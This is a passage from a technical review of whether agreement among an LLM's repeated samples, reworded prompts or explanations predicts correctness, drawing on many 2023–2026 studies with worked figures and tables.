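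The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used, which makes their data less reliable. Ding also suspects that a few GPQA questions have the wrong answer in the key, which would make a model look confidently wrong when it is right. To check the main result, Ding reran 48 questions with recorded versions and a single prompt. Agreement averaged 89 percent for gpt-4.1 and 82 percent for mini, though both got 48 percent right. The rerun supports the finding that the larger model was more consistent without being more accurate, but it was too small to confirm the difference in correlations.

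Part of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and found that mini's majority accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent and gpt-4.1's from 46 to 39, though with so few questions the margins of error overlap. Mini's majority answer had the same content under every ordering on only 35 percent of the questions, and gpt-4.1's on 56 percent. Both models also chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content. On the law test, however, Ku found that shuffling changed the six stronger models' accuracy by at most 0.3 points. A user can easily check for this bias by shuffling the options between samples.

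Lucky guesses also limit what agreement can show on multiple-choice tests. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates the limit for a model that knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest at random, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c. Nothing in the model's output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the best possible AUROC for any confidence score is K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a. Google's Gemma-3-12B got 38.6 percent of GPQA right. On these assumptions, it knew about 18 percent of the answers and guessed 53 percent of the ones it got right. The best possible AUROC is then 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605.

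Agreement predicted correctness much better on open-ended mathematics, where a model rarely gets the right number by guessing. Althoubi found AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96 for two Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Agreement can also reduce the number of samples needed, even where it can't establish that an answer is trustworthy. In a simulation on the students' data, Ding stopped sampling once the answers had reached a consensus, which cut the average from 50 samples to 20 with no increase in errors.

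### Where the repeated wrong answers come from

When most samples give the same wrong answer, the model might favor that answer on that question, so independent draws keep producing it. Or the samples in a batch might resemble one another more than a fixed preference would explain. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, using Ding's data, in which several students had often run the same question.

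The researchers held out one student's run in which the majority was wrong, and used the other runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer to that question. They then simulated batches of 50 independent votes with those probabilities, kept the batches in which a wrong answer won, and compared the agreement in them with the agreement in the real run. The part that the simulation reproduces, which they call "mechanical", made up 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA, but only 59 to 78 percent on AIME.

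The students' different prompts may account for much of the remainder. If different students' prompts lead the model toward different wrong numbers, the average preference across students will be flatter than the preference within any single run. Zhang and colleagues found that letting preferences vary between runs more than explained the gap on AIME. They also collected new samples from five open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma4-26B and Gemma4-31B), using one prompt throughout, and the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement in these samples on both question sets. Both the models and the procedure had changed, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

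Full coverage is close to what we should expect from true resamples, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers the wrong answer. A misconception from training and a habit of avoiding option D would both count as mechanical.

Reasoning before the answer appears to strengthen such preferences. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate this effect, because the two usually differ in training too. Althoubi therefore used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can each answer with or without a reasoning stage using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five test sets eight times in each mode. Four more models from the Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families brought the total to 74,944 samples.

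Althoubi's measure, the collision index, is the probability that two wrong answers drawn from the samples for a problem are the same:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If six of eight samples are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. It is 1 if all the wrong samples give the same answer and 0 if they all differ. The table gives the average index for each test set.

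| Test set | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If the reasoning switch had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises would be about 1 in 1,000. They aren't fully independent, because they come from two sets of weights. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

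On MATH-500, voting over eight samples reduced errors by about a quarter, both for models that reasoned and for models that didn't. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models gained fewer points because only 4 to 5 percent of their answers were wrong before voting, compared with 10 to 16 percent for the others.

Reasoning models make fewer errors, but their errors agree with each other more often, and these two effects roughly cancel here. How errors are distributed can decide a vote only on problems where fewer than half of the samples are correct. On those problems, the vote was right 9.8 percent of the time for reasoning models and 14.4 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But switching reasoning on cut the share of such problems from 37 to 14 percent, because the model was right more often. Someone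 checking individual answers will therefore see fewer errors from a reasoning model, but each one is more likely to come with high agreement.

### Whether a second model repeats the error

If stable errors were specific to particular models, asking a second model would expose many of them. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error.

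They used this to improve the probe. They had a second model read the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two scores. For Llama3.1-8B's stable errors on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.866. When they trained the probes on trivia questions instead and tested them on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.729 to 0.829.

Large second models from a different family helped most, though perhaps mainly because of their size. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama3.1-70B alone reached 0.874, and adding the probe on Qwen itself raised this only to 0.879. Training the probes also requires questions with known answers, even if those questions are on another subject.

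Ding found more overlap in a smaller test on 46 GPQA questions, which drew ten samples per question from three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and compared their majority answers with gpt-4.1's. Haiku and gpt-4.1 both missed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected from their general preferences among the options. Sonnet and gpt-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, also well above chance. Opus and gpt-4.1 did so on 6 of 12, which may be a coincidence. All four models missed the same six questions, though mistakes in the answer key could explain some of those.

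These figures conflict less than they seem to. Ding counts only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues start from one model's stable errors and include questions the other model got right. If gpt-4.1 missed about half of the 46 questions, as its overall accuracy suggests, then each Claude model repeated between a quarter and two fifths of gpt-4.1's errors. That is still well above 9.6 percent, but GPQA has only three wrong options per question, while Tan and colleagues used free-form answers and required every sample to repeat the error. A second model seems to catch many stable errors, but agreement between models from different companies is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be.

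### Cutting the reasoning short

A plain vote counts every sample equally, and researchers have long tried to give the better ones more weight. Wang and colleagues weighted each sample by the probability the model assigned to it, and got almost the same accuracy as a plain vote. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence across eight model settings and five test sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting.

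Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, had more success with a signal that requires new samples. They cut each chain of thought at 75 percent of its length, had the model regenerate the rest, and checked whether it reached the same answer. Correct chains did so more often than wrong ones for each of five models (GPT-OSS-120B and 20B, Nemotron3-30B, Nemotron2-9B and Ministral3-14B) on each of four sets of olympiad-style science and mathematics problems.

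The size of the difference varied widely across models and problem sets. On a set of science olympiad problems, GPT-OSS-120B returned to its answer 66 percent of the time when the answer was correct and 22 percent when it was wrong. For Nemotron2-9B on the same problems, the figures were 45 and 38 percent. On the 2025 AIME problems, GPT-OSS-120B returned to 96 percent of its correct answers, but also to 62 percent of its wrong ones.

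Iwase and colleagues use the signal to weight votes. An answer gets a full vote if both the original chain and its regenerated version reach it, and a smaller vote, down to one eighth, if only one does. With this weighting, a correct answer that would lose a plain vote can win. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 40 percent of the time, with return rates of 66 percent for correct answers and 22 percent for wrong ones. The correct answer then appears twice in 0.40 × 0.66, or 26 percent, of the pairs, and the wrong one in 0.60 × 0.22, or 13 percent. The remaining pairs contain one of each and cancel out, so the correct answer wins.

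Iwase and colleagues prove that with two possible answers and enough samples, the weighted vote finds the correct one whenever the model's chance of being right exceeds r_W/(r_C + r_W), where r_C and r_W are the return rates for correct and wrong answers. With the rates in this example, the threshold is 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for a plain vote.

Prefix consistency also saves computation. Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needed to reach 99 percent of the improvement that plain voting eventually gives. Prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting, and 21 times fewer in the best case. It helped little where single samples were already nearly as accurate as a vote, and it used more tokens than plain voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME.

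Prefix consistency was better than the other confidence scores at identifying which of a model's answers to the same problem was correct in 15 of the 20 combinations, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. These figures cover only problems on which the model gave at least one right and one wrong answer. They don't measure how often a model returns to its answer on problems where every sample is wrong, and ordinary resampling misses those problems too.

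## Asking the question in other words

Repeated samples all come from the same prompt, so an answer that depends on the prompt's exact wording will keep recurring. If the question has only one right answer and the model answers a paraphrase differently, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, and a user can tell this without knowing the right answer.

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 who had won medals in Olympic downhill skiing. Its answers matched on 88.9 percent of the questions when the same prompt was run twice, but on only 61.5 percent when the prompt was paraphrased. GPT-3.5 had written the paraphrases itself, so the comparison did not depend on someone else's judgment of which questions are equivalent.

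In other uses of models, too, rewording a prompt changes the output more than repeating it does. *JudgeSense* (2026) found this on all four tasks it gave to models acting as judges. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models scored a robot's progress from images, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) compared lists of recommended products. The lists overlapped by 50 to 61 percent between runs of one prompt and by 29 percent between cosmetic rewordings, less than the 33 percent between two providers' models given the same prompt.

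These comparisons are informative because each includes repeated runs of the same wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each wording only once, so its estimate of the effect of wording also includes sampling noise, and it presents that estimate as an upper bound.

### Ten kinds of change on financial exams

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested how well consistency across altered versions of a question predicts correctness. They took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the CFA exam for investment analysts, the CMT exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which asks for free-form calculations from financial tables. One model altered each question in up to ten ways, writing three versions for each way, and a second model checked the results. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the original and altered questions.

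Each observation in the table is one question under one kind of change. It counts as consistent if the original and its three versions score at least 0.8 on an entropy-based measure of agreement.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistency is useful evidence that an answer is wrong, but consistency is much weaker evidence that it is right. Inconsistency occurred with 39.8 percent of wrong answers (801 of 2,014) and 7.5 percent of right ones (1,577 of 21,156), so it multiplies the odds of error by about 5.3. Consistency occurred with 92.5 percent of right answers and 60.2 percent of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds of correctness by only about 1.5. The odds that an answer is right are 10.5 to 1 before checking consistency, 16 to 1 if the answer is consistent,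 and 2 to 1 if it isn't.

The asymmetry exists because most wrong answers were consistent too. Even if every right answer had been consistent, the multiplier for consistency would have been only 1/0.602, or about 1.7. A much higher multiplier would require a test that makes more of the wrong answers vary.

Someone who rechecked only the inconsistent answers would review 10 percent of the total and find 40 percent of the errors, about one for every three answers checked. Checking at random would find one for every eleven to twelve. But rechecking only inconsistent answers would miss the other 60 percent of the errors. That share ranged from 48 percent on the easier CFA level to 83 percent on FinQA, so a method that works fairly well on one kind of question may miss most of the errors on another.

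Zhang and colleagues also report that raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 hardly changes the number of consistent errors, and that 77.7 percent of these errors repeat the same wrong answer in every version. On the multiple-choice questions, both results follow from the formula. If one of four answers differs, the score falls to 0.59, so any higher threshold requires all four to match. The number of identical cases, 942, equals the number of consistent errors on the three multiple-choice sets. The 77.7 percent therefore seems to reflect the mix of question types, and it doesn't measure how persistent the models' errors are.

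A second model would have caught fewer errors than one might hope. Both models were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 question-and-change pairs they had in common, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were unrelated. On 159 of the 282, both were consistently wrong. Part of the overlap presumably comes from questions that are hard for any model.

The multipliers are less precise than 23,170 observations would suggest, because the same 800 questions recur under different changes. Several of the changes aren't paraphrases, since some add irrelevant text or true background information and one negates the question, which changes the correct answer. For paraphrases alone, consistent errors made up 5.3 percent of GPT 5.5's observations and 6.4 percent of Claude's. When the researchers repeated the question and varied only the request for reasoning, the figures were 4.9 and 5.0 percent. The two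 models' consistent errors therefore seem to persist through rewording about as well as through repetition.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Rewording a whole test often has little effect on a model's total score, because the model gets about as many questions newly right as newly wrong. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions in their original wording and in several paraphrases, with random sampling switched off. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 percent with the original wording and 38.4 percent when the researchers used each question's majority grade across wordings. But the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade on 13.9 percent of the questions, and the grade varied across wordings on 29.7 percent.

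Answers were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a grade could change without any answer being correct. Qwen3-1.7B got about 1 percent of SimpleQA right, yet 47 percent of the questions received mixed grades. Nearly all of those changes must have been between answering wrongly and declining to answer.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, found much larger effects. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of the GSM8K grade-school problems as originally written. It solved 99.2 percent in at least one wording, but only 38.2 percent in every wording. The gap between those two measures averaged 75 percentage points across all models and benchmarks.

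A gap that wide can arise even if a model isn't very sensitive to wording. If a model had an independent 95 percent chance of answering each rewording correctly, it would get all 20 right only 36 percent of the time. Scores that require every answer to be right depend heavily on the number of rewordings, so they can't be compared between studies that used different numbers.

Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain, while weak ones often gain more. This is partly because a model that gets 95 percent right can gain at most five points. Their results by type of rewording are more informative. Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 49 percent of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding whitespace did so for 12 percent. Mostly the same rewordings did the most damage across models. High confidence gave only partial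 protection, since rewording still changed 18.5 percent of the correct answers to which a model had assigned the highest probabilities into wrong ones.

Average scores can also change when the same change is made to every question. In *PROOF* (2026), an instruction to be concise lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 27 points and raised Granite-3.3-8B's by 15, although the facts, options and correct answers stayed the same.

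### Faulty scoring and faulty paraphrases

Some of this instability may come from the way researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models the same questions with 12 versions of the surrounding instructions. When they scored Gemma-2 on one set of science questions by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

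This shows that rigid scoring can make a model look far less stable than it is, though individual answers may still be unstable. When people graded a sample of the answers in the same study, correctness changed with the instructions on 27 percent of the questions. On GPQA, the graduate-level science set, the figure was 48 percent. Hua and colleagues did not reword the questions, so their results bear only indirectly on paraphrases. The studies by Faghih and colleagues and by Thakur and colleagues accepted equivalent answers in different forms, so rigid scoring probably explains little of what they found.

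A paraphrase can also change the question by accident. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, had models rewrite mathematics problems and then solve only the rewritten version. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.6 to 57.2 percent. The researchers inspected such cases and found that rewriting had sometimes lost information. A vote over the answers from the original and four rewriting methods still raised accuracy to 72.4 percent, although a vote over five ordinary resamples would probably have helped too. *Just rephrase it!* (2024), an early proposal to measure confidence by agreement across rewordings, also suggests that some of its rewordings may have destroyed the question's meaning.

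Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases most carefully. Two automatic checks compared each paraphrase with its original, and five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. The people agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98 percent of pairs, depending on the question set, with the lowest agreement on GSM8K (92.4 percent). If the other 7.6 percent were all faulty paraphrases, nearly half of all sets of eight would contain at least one. Any measure that requires success on every paraphrase is therefore very sensitive to such faults.

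The researchers therefore repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which the original answer differed from the majority fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7 to 13.1 percent for Llama-3-8B. Faulty paraphrases may account for a third to a half of the stronger models' small instability on GSM8K, but for very little of Llama-3-8B's.

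Thakur and colleagues used a model, not people, to check their rewordings. Replacing that model with another changed the results only modestly, but different models may miss the same errors. Some of the rewordings deliberately remove content or add ambiguity, which risks changing the problem. The paper prints part of one that turns a problem about the thickness of four books into a string of questions. The printed part gives no measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. If the full rewording also leaves out the measurements, that reply was correct.

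Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, so their results can be roughly compared. Faghih and colleagues found that the model's answers disagreed on 22 percent of the problems, while Thakur and colleagues found that it was right in some wordings and wrong in others on 71 percent. Thakur and colleagues used more rewordings, but that can't explain most of the difference, since they found that eight per problem would have revealed 88 percent of the unstable problems. Their wider range of changes, and perhaps looser checking, must explain much of the rest. The lower figure is probably closer to what happens when people ask the same question in different words.

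*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) finds ambiguous questions by checking whether a model's answers conflict when the question is reworded. Many questions that people had labeled unambiguous also produced conflicting answers, so this test and human labels may differ on which questions are clear.

### What one success among many shows

Researchers disagree about what a model knows when it answers some wordings of a question correctly and others wrongly. Faghih and colleagues argue that a single correct answer is strong evidence of knowledge. There are thousands of cities, so a model that names Paris as the capital of France in response to even one wording is unlikely to have guessed. On this view, the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording approximates how much it knows, and the share it gets right in every wording measures how much it can retrieve reliably.

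Ohmer and colleagues treat the same pattern as a lack of understanding. A person who knows that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus will give the same facts under either name. They argue that if a model's answer depends on which expression the question uses, the model hasn't connected both expressions to one meaning.

A single success is weak evidence when guessing is easy. Someone who guessed independently at random on each of 20 wordings of a four-option question would have a 99.7 percent chance of being right at least once. Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rises from 55 to 92 percent if a question counts as correct when the model gets any one wording right, and much of that increase could be luck. Even with open questions, a model may be choosing among a few plausible candidates, such as the medalists of one Olympic event.

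Faghih and colleagues tried to recover the hidden knowledge by having models paraphrase each SimpleQA question several times before answering it, with mixed results. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent because it declined to answer far less often. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was right. GPT-4.1 did better: its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong ones.

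Training can narrow the gap between solving a problem in one wording and solving it in every wording. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 competition mathematics problems and drew 16 samples per paraphrase. They counted a paraphrase as solved if at least one sample was right. They tested each model before any training on worked solutions, after they had trained it on stronger models' solutions, and in its developer's finished release.

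| Model | Stage | Solved in all three wordings | Solved in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before | 26% | 53% |
| | After training on solutions | 58% | 75% |
| | Developer's version | 84% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Before | 33% | 55% |
| | After training on solutions | 65% | 81% |
| | Developer's version | 87% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Before | 5% | 22% |
| | After training on solutions | 21% | 46% |
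| | Developer's version | 20% | 45% |

Before training, Qwen3-4B failed to solve 51 percent of the problems it could solve in some wording when they were worded in at least one other way. For the developer's version, the figure was only 6 percent. DeepSeek-Math-7B's developer used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, but the resulting version was no more robust to rewording than the one Li and colleagues had trained on solutions.

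However, these figures reflect chance as well as sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each sample, whatever the wording. Within 16 samples, it will solve a given paraphrase 56 percent of the time. It will solve at least one of three paraphrases 91 percent of the time, but all three only 18 percent of the time. The problem would usually look sensitive to wording even though it isn't. At a 20 percent chance per sample, the model would solve all three 92 percent of the time. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore reflect a higher chance of success on every sample, with no change in how the model handles wording.

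Some correct answers also hold up better than others when the question changes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, recorded models' internal activations just before they answered and measured how much these shifted when the wording, format, context or language changed. They then took questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in the original wording and altered them using a type of change left out of the measurement. The model answered correctly 83.8 percent of the time where its activations had been stable and 66.3 percent where they hadn't. This correlation doesn't establish that unstable activations cause the errors.

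Both sides can be right about different things. One success on an open question suggests that the model can produce the answer, which helps in deciding how to train or prompt it. But a model that fails many natural rephrasings of a question doesn't understand it in the sense used here, and a user without an answer key can't tell which of several conflicting answers is correct.

### When the repeated answer is wrong

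Ohmer and colleagues argue that consistent wrong answers are better evidence of a single underlying idea than consistent right ones. Suppose a model names Rabat as the capital of Morocco in both English and German. It may have learned the fact separately from English and German texts. If it says Marrakesh in both languages, separate learning is less plausible, because both sets of texts would have to contain the same mistake. It is then more likely that the model draws on one shared belief in both languages.

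Their results suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned many of its answers separately. It was always more consistent across wordings and languages when its original answer was right, and this difference was larger than the one between repeated runs of the same prompt. It was also generally better at questions about a country's writers and companies when asked in that country's language. For example, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost 4 points higher in Dutch than its average across languages.

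The argument assumes that the error is rare in the training text. A model could easily pick up a common mistake, such as taking Sydney for Australia's capital, separately in several languages. Multiple-choice tests weaken the argument further, since there are only a few wrong options to agree on. In the financial exams, 136 of the consistent errors persisted when the researchers shuffled the options, so a preference for a particular letter can't explain them. They could come from a mistaken idea about finance, a wrong answer key, or a superficially attractive wrong option. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the chosen options alone, but the model's stated reasons for choosing them might help.

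## Comparing the reasons and not only the answers

A user who reads a model's reasons can catch faults that don't show in the final answer, but reading them takes time and often expertise. Researchers have tried to automate part of this work by measuring whether the reasons in different samples match. This helps only if sound reasons recur more reliably than faulty ones.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

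In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), seven evaluators read models' solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each was a former national olympiad medalist or had or was pursuing a relevant doctorate. The table covers problems that ask for a specific final answer.

| Model | Right final answers | Fully correct solutions among these |
|---|---|---|
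| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

These percentages could come from as few as 48 right answers in total, three of them with fully correct solutions, so the figures for individual models may be rough.

The evaluators also required a fully correct solution to address every part of the problem without a significant error. One problem asks for all functions f on the real numbers for which f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model tested some simple forms, noticed that f(x) = kx works, and gave that as its answer. The answer is right, but the model never showed that no other function works, which is most of the problem. The same method would give an incomplete answer to any problem that also has a less obvious solution.

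Drawing more samples does not remove right answers that rest on faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, drew up to 256 solutions per problem from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models. They picked one solution with a reward model, a program trained to score solutions, and had people read it. They counted a right answer as a false positive if the solution skipped essential steps or contained a serious error. Accuracy rose with the number of samples both when they counted all right answers and when they excluded false positives, but the gap between the two accuracies remained. False positives were more common on harder problems. On AIME, they made up a larger share of right answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a far smaller model specialized in mathematics.

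*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the faults in solutions that reach the right answer into six kinds. Four annotators read solutions by a small Qwen3 model that had been rewarded in training only for correct final answers.

| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
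| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value | 15 |

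In one example of a miracle step, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfied an equation. After two guesses failed, it tried the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining how it found them, and checked only the case n = 1.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer in such cases, so they made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of those with other faults. This is consistent with the model having memorized some answers, though the researchers point out that it is only a correlation. A model that has memorized an answer may well repeat it in nearly every sample, so high agreement would be weak evidence of how it would do on a new problem.

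In 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the model reached the right answer at least once on about 58 percent of the problems, but it did so with sound reasoning on only 27 percent. Someone who made 1,024 random guesses per problem, each a whole number from 0 to 999, would be right at least once on 64 percent of the problems.

Later models do much better. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the small model, in 32 attempts, reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning. On these problems, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates are probably lower on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems that tend to produce faulty reasoning. Rewarding the small model for its reasoning instead of its final answer also helped, reducing miracle steps from 175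 to 50. But irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote out more of its work.

### How far raters agree about reasons

These counts depend on the judgment of whoever reads the solutions. Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If two raters agree on 80 percent of cases and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

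In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had twelve models solve school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5, in a separate call, then inspected each response and classified the failures. One category was "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of the eleven languages judged 179 of the responses. Their agreement with Claude Sonnet 5, measured by kappa, was 0.93 on whether the answer was right, but only 0.09 on whether a failure was a compositional collapse.

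Beesetty traced most of the gap to the inspector's instructions, so the second figure doesn't prove that nobody can classify reasoning reliably. A second native speaker of each language judged the same failures, and the two people agreed at a kappa of 0.66 on the 121 clear cases. When Beesetty gave the inspector the same instructions as the people, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Still, even two people with the same instructions agreed much less about the type of failure than raters did about the answer.

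Overlapping categories make the problem worse. Half of the failures in Beesetty's data showed evidence of more than one category, and the program assigned whichever it checked first. Collapse accounted for 26 to 76 percent of failures, depending on the order of the checks. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems also omitted a necessary clause, so the inspector attributed mistakes to the models that came from the question.

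Deciding whether a solution is sound may be easier than naming its fault. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on soundness with those of experts and found an F1 score of 0.90, which requires catching most faulty solutions and rarely flagging sound ones. In an earlier study of false positives, Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o and several open models inadequate as judges. The two studies used different solutions, but stronger judges have probably made automatic checking more promising.

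### Measuring whether explanations match

Comparing explanations with each other requires no verdict on whether they are sound. In an early attempt, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, drew five resamples for each question and also asked it in ten paraphrases. They compared every resulting explanation with the original one. For each step in one explanation, a program checks whether the other contains an equivalent step. The agreement between explanations a and b is then

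Agreement = (matched steps in a + matched steps in b) / (all steps in a + all steps in b)

In the baker's problem, sample A has two steps, and sample C has the same two plus a third for the 60 rolls sold. Four of the five steps across the two samples have a match, so the agreement is 0.8. Sample D counts trays instead of rolls and shares no steps with A, so their agreement is 0, although both solutions are sound.

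Tanneru and colleagues report that explanations of right answers agreed more than explanations of wrong ones, but their significance tests only partly support this. They used 100 questions from each of five sets and tested resampling and paraphrasing separately, which makes ten comparisons per model. For GPT-3.5, none of the ten differences was significant, and in three of them the explanations of wrong answers agreed more. For the older InstructGPT, four were significant, all on mathematics. The measure also partly reflects whether the answers themselves agree, because samples that reach different answers will usually differ in their final steps.

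The score proposed by Shukla and colleagues avoids this mixing by comparing only the samples that gave the most common answer. A language model trained to detect entailment estimates the probability that each of two claims follows from the other, and the distance between the claims is 1 minus the average of those two probabilities. The program then pairs up the claims of two explanations in order, at the lowest total distance, and adds 1 for each claim left without a partner. Dividing by the number of claims in the longer explanation gives a distance d between 0 and 1. For k samples that share the most common answer, the stability is

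S = 1 − [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ d(i, j)

where the sum runs over every pair of samples. If claims either match perfectly or not at all, samples A and C are a third apart, and D is at distance 1 from both. The average distance is 0.78, so the stability is 0.22.

Shukla and colleagues use entailment because methods that need less compute, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers and compare the lists, can score contradictory claims as similar. For example, "12 × 15 = 180" and "12 × 15 = 170" differ by one digit, but only the first is true. No one has yet tested whether the entailment measure predicts errors.

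An explanation also has a structure, in which some steps depend on others. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, have the model list the subquestions it needs to settle, answer each one, and connect the answers into a graph. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other, where replacing a step with one of similar meaning counts as a small change. The uncertainty score is the variance of these distances over all pairs of samples. Explanations that are all equally far from one another therefore get the same low score as identical explanations, because the distances don't vary in either case.

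Da and colleagues tested their score against a measure of faithfulness, so their results don't show whether stable explanations accompany right answers. They describe the graph method as consistently better than four simpler measures, but in their main results it had the strongest correlation in the expected direction for only six of ten combinations of model and question set. With a version of DeepSeek-R1 on grade-school mathematics, the older step-matching measure had a correlation of −0.40, which was stronger than the graph method's −0.22.

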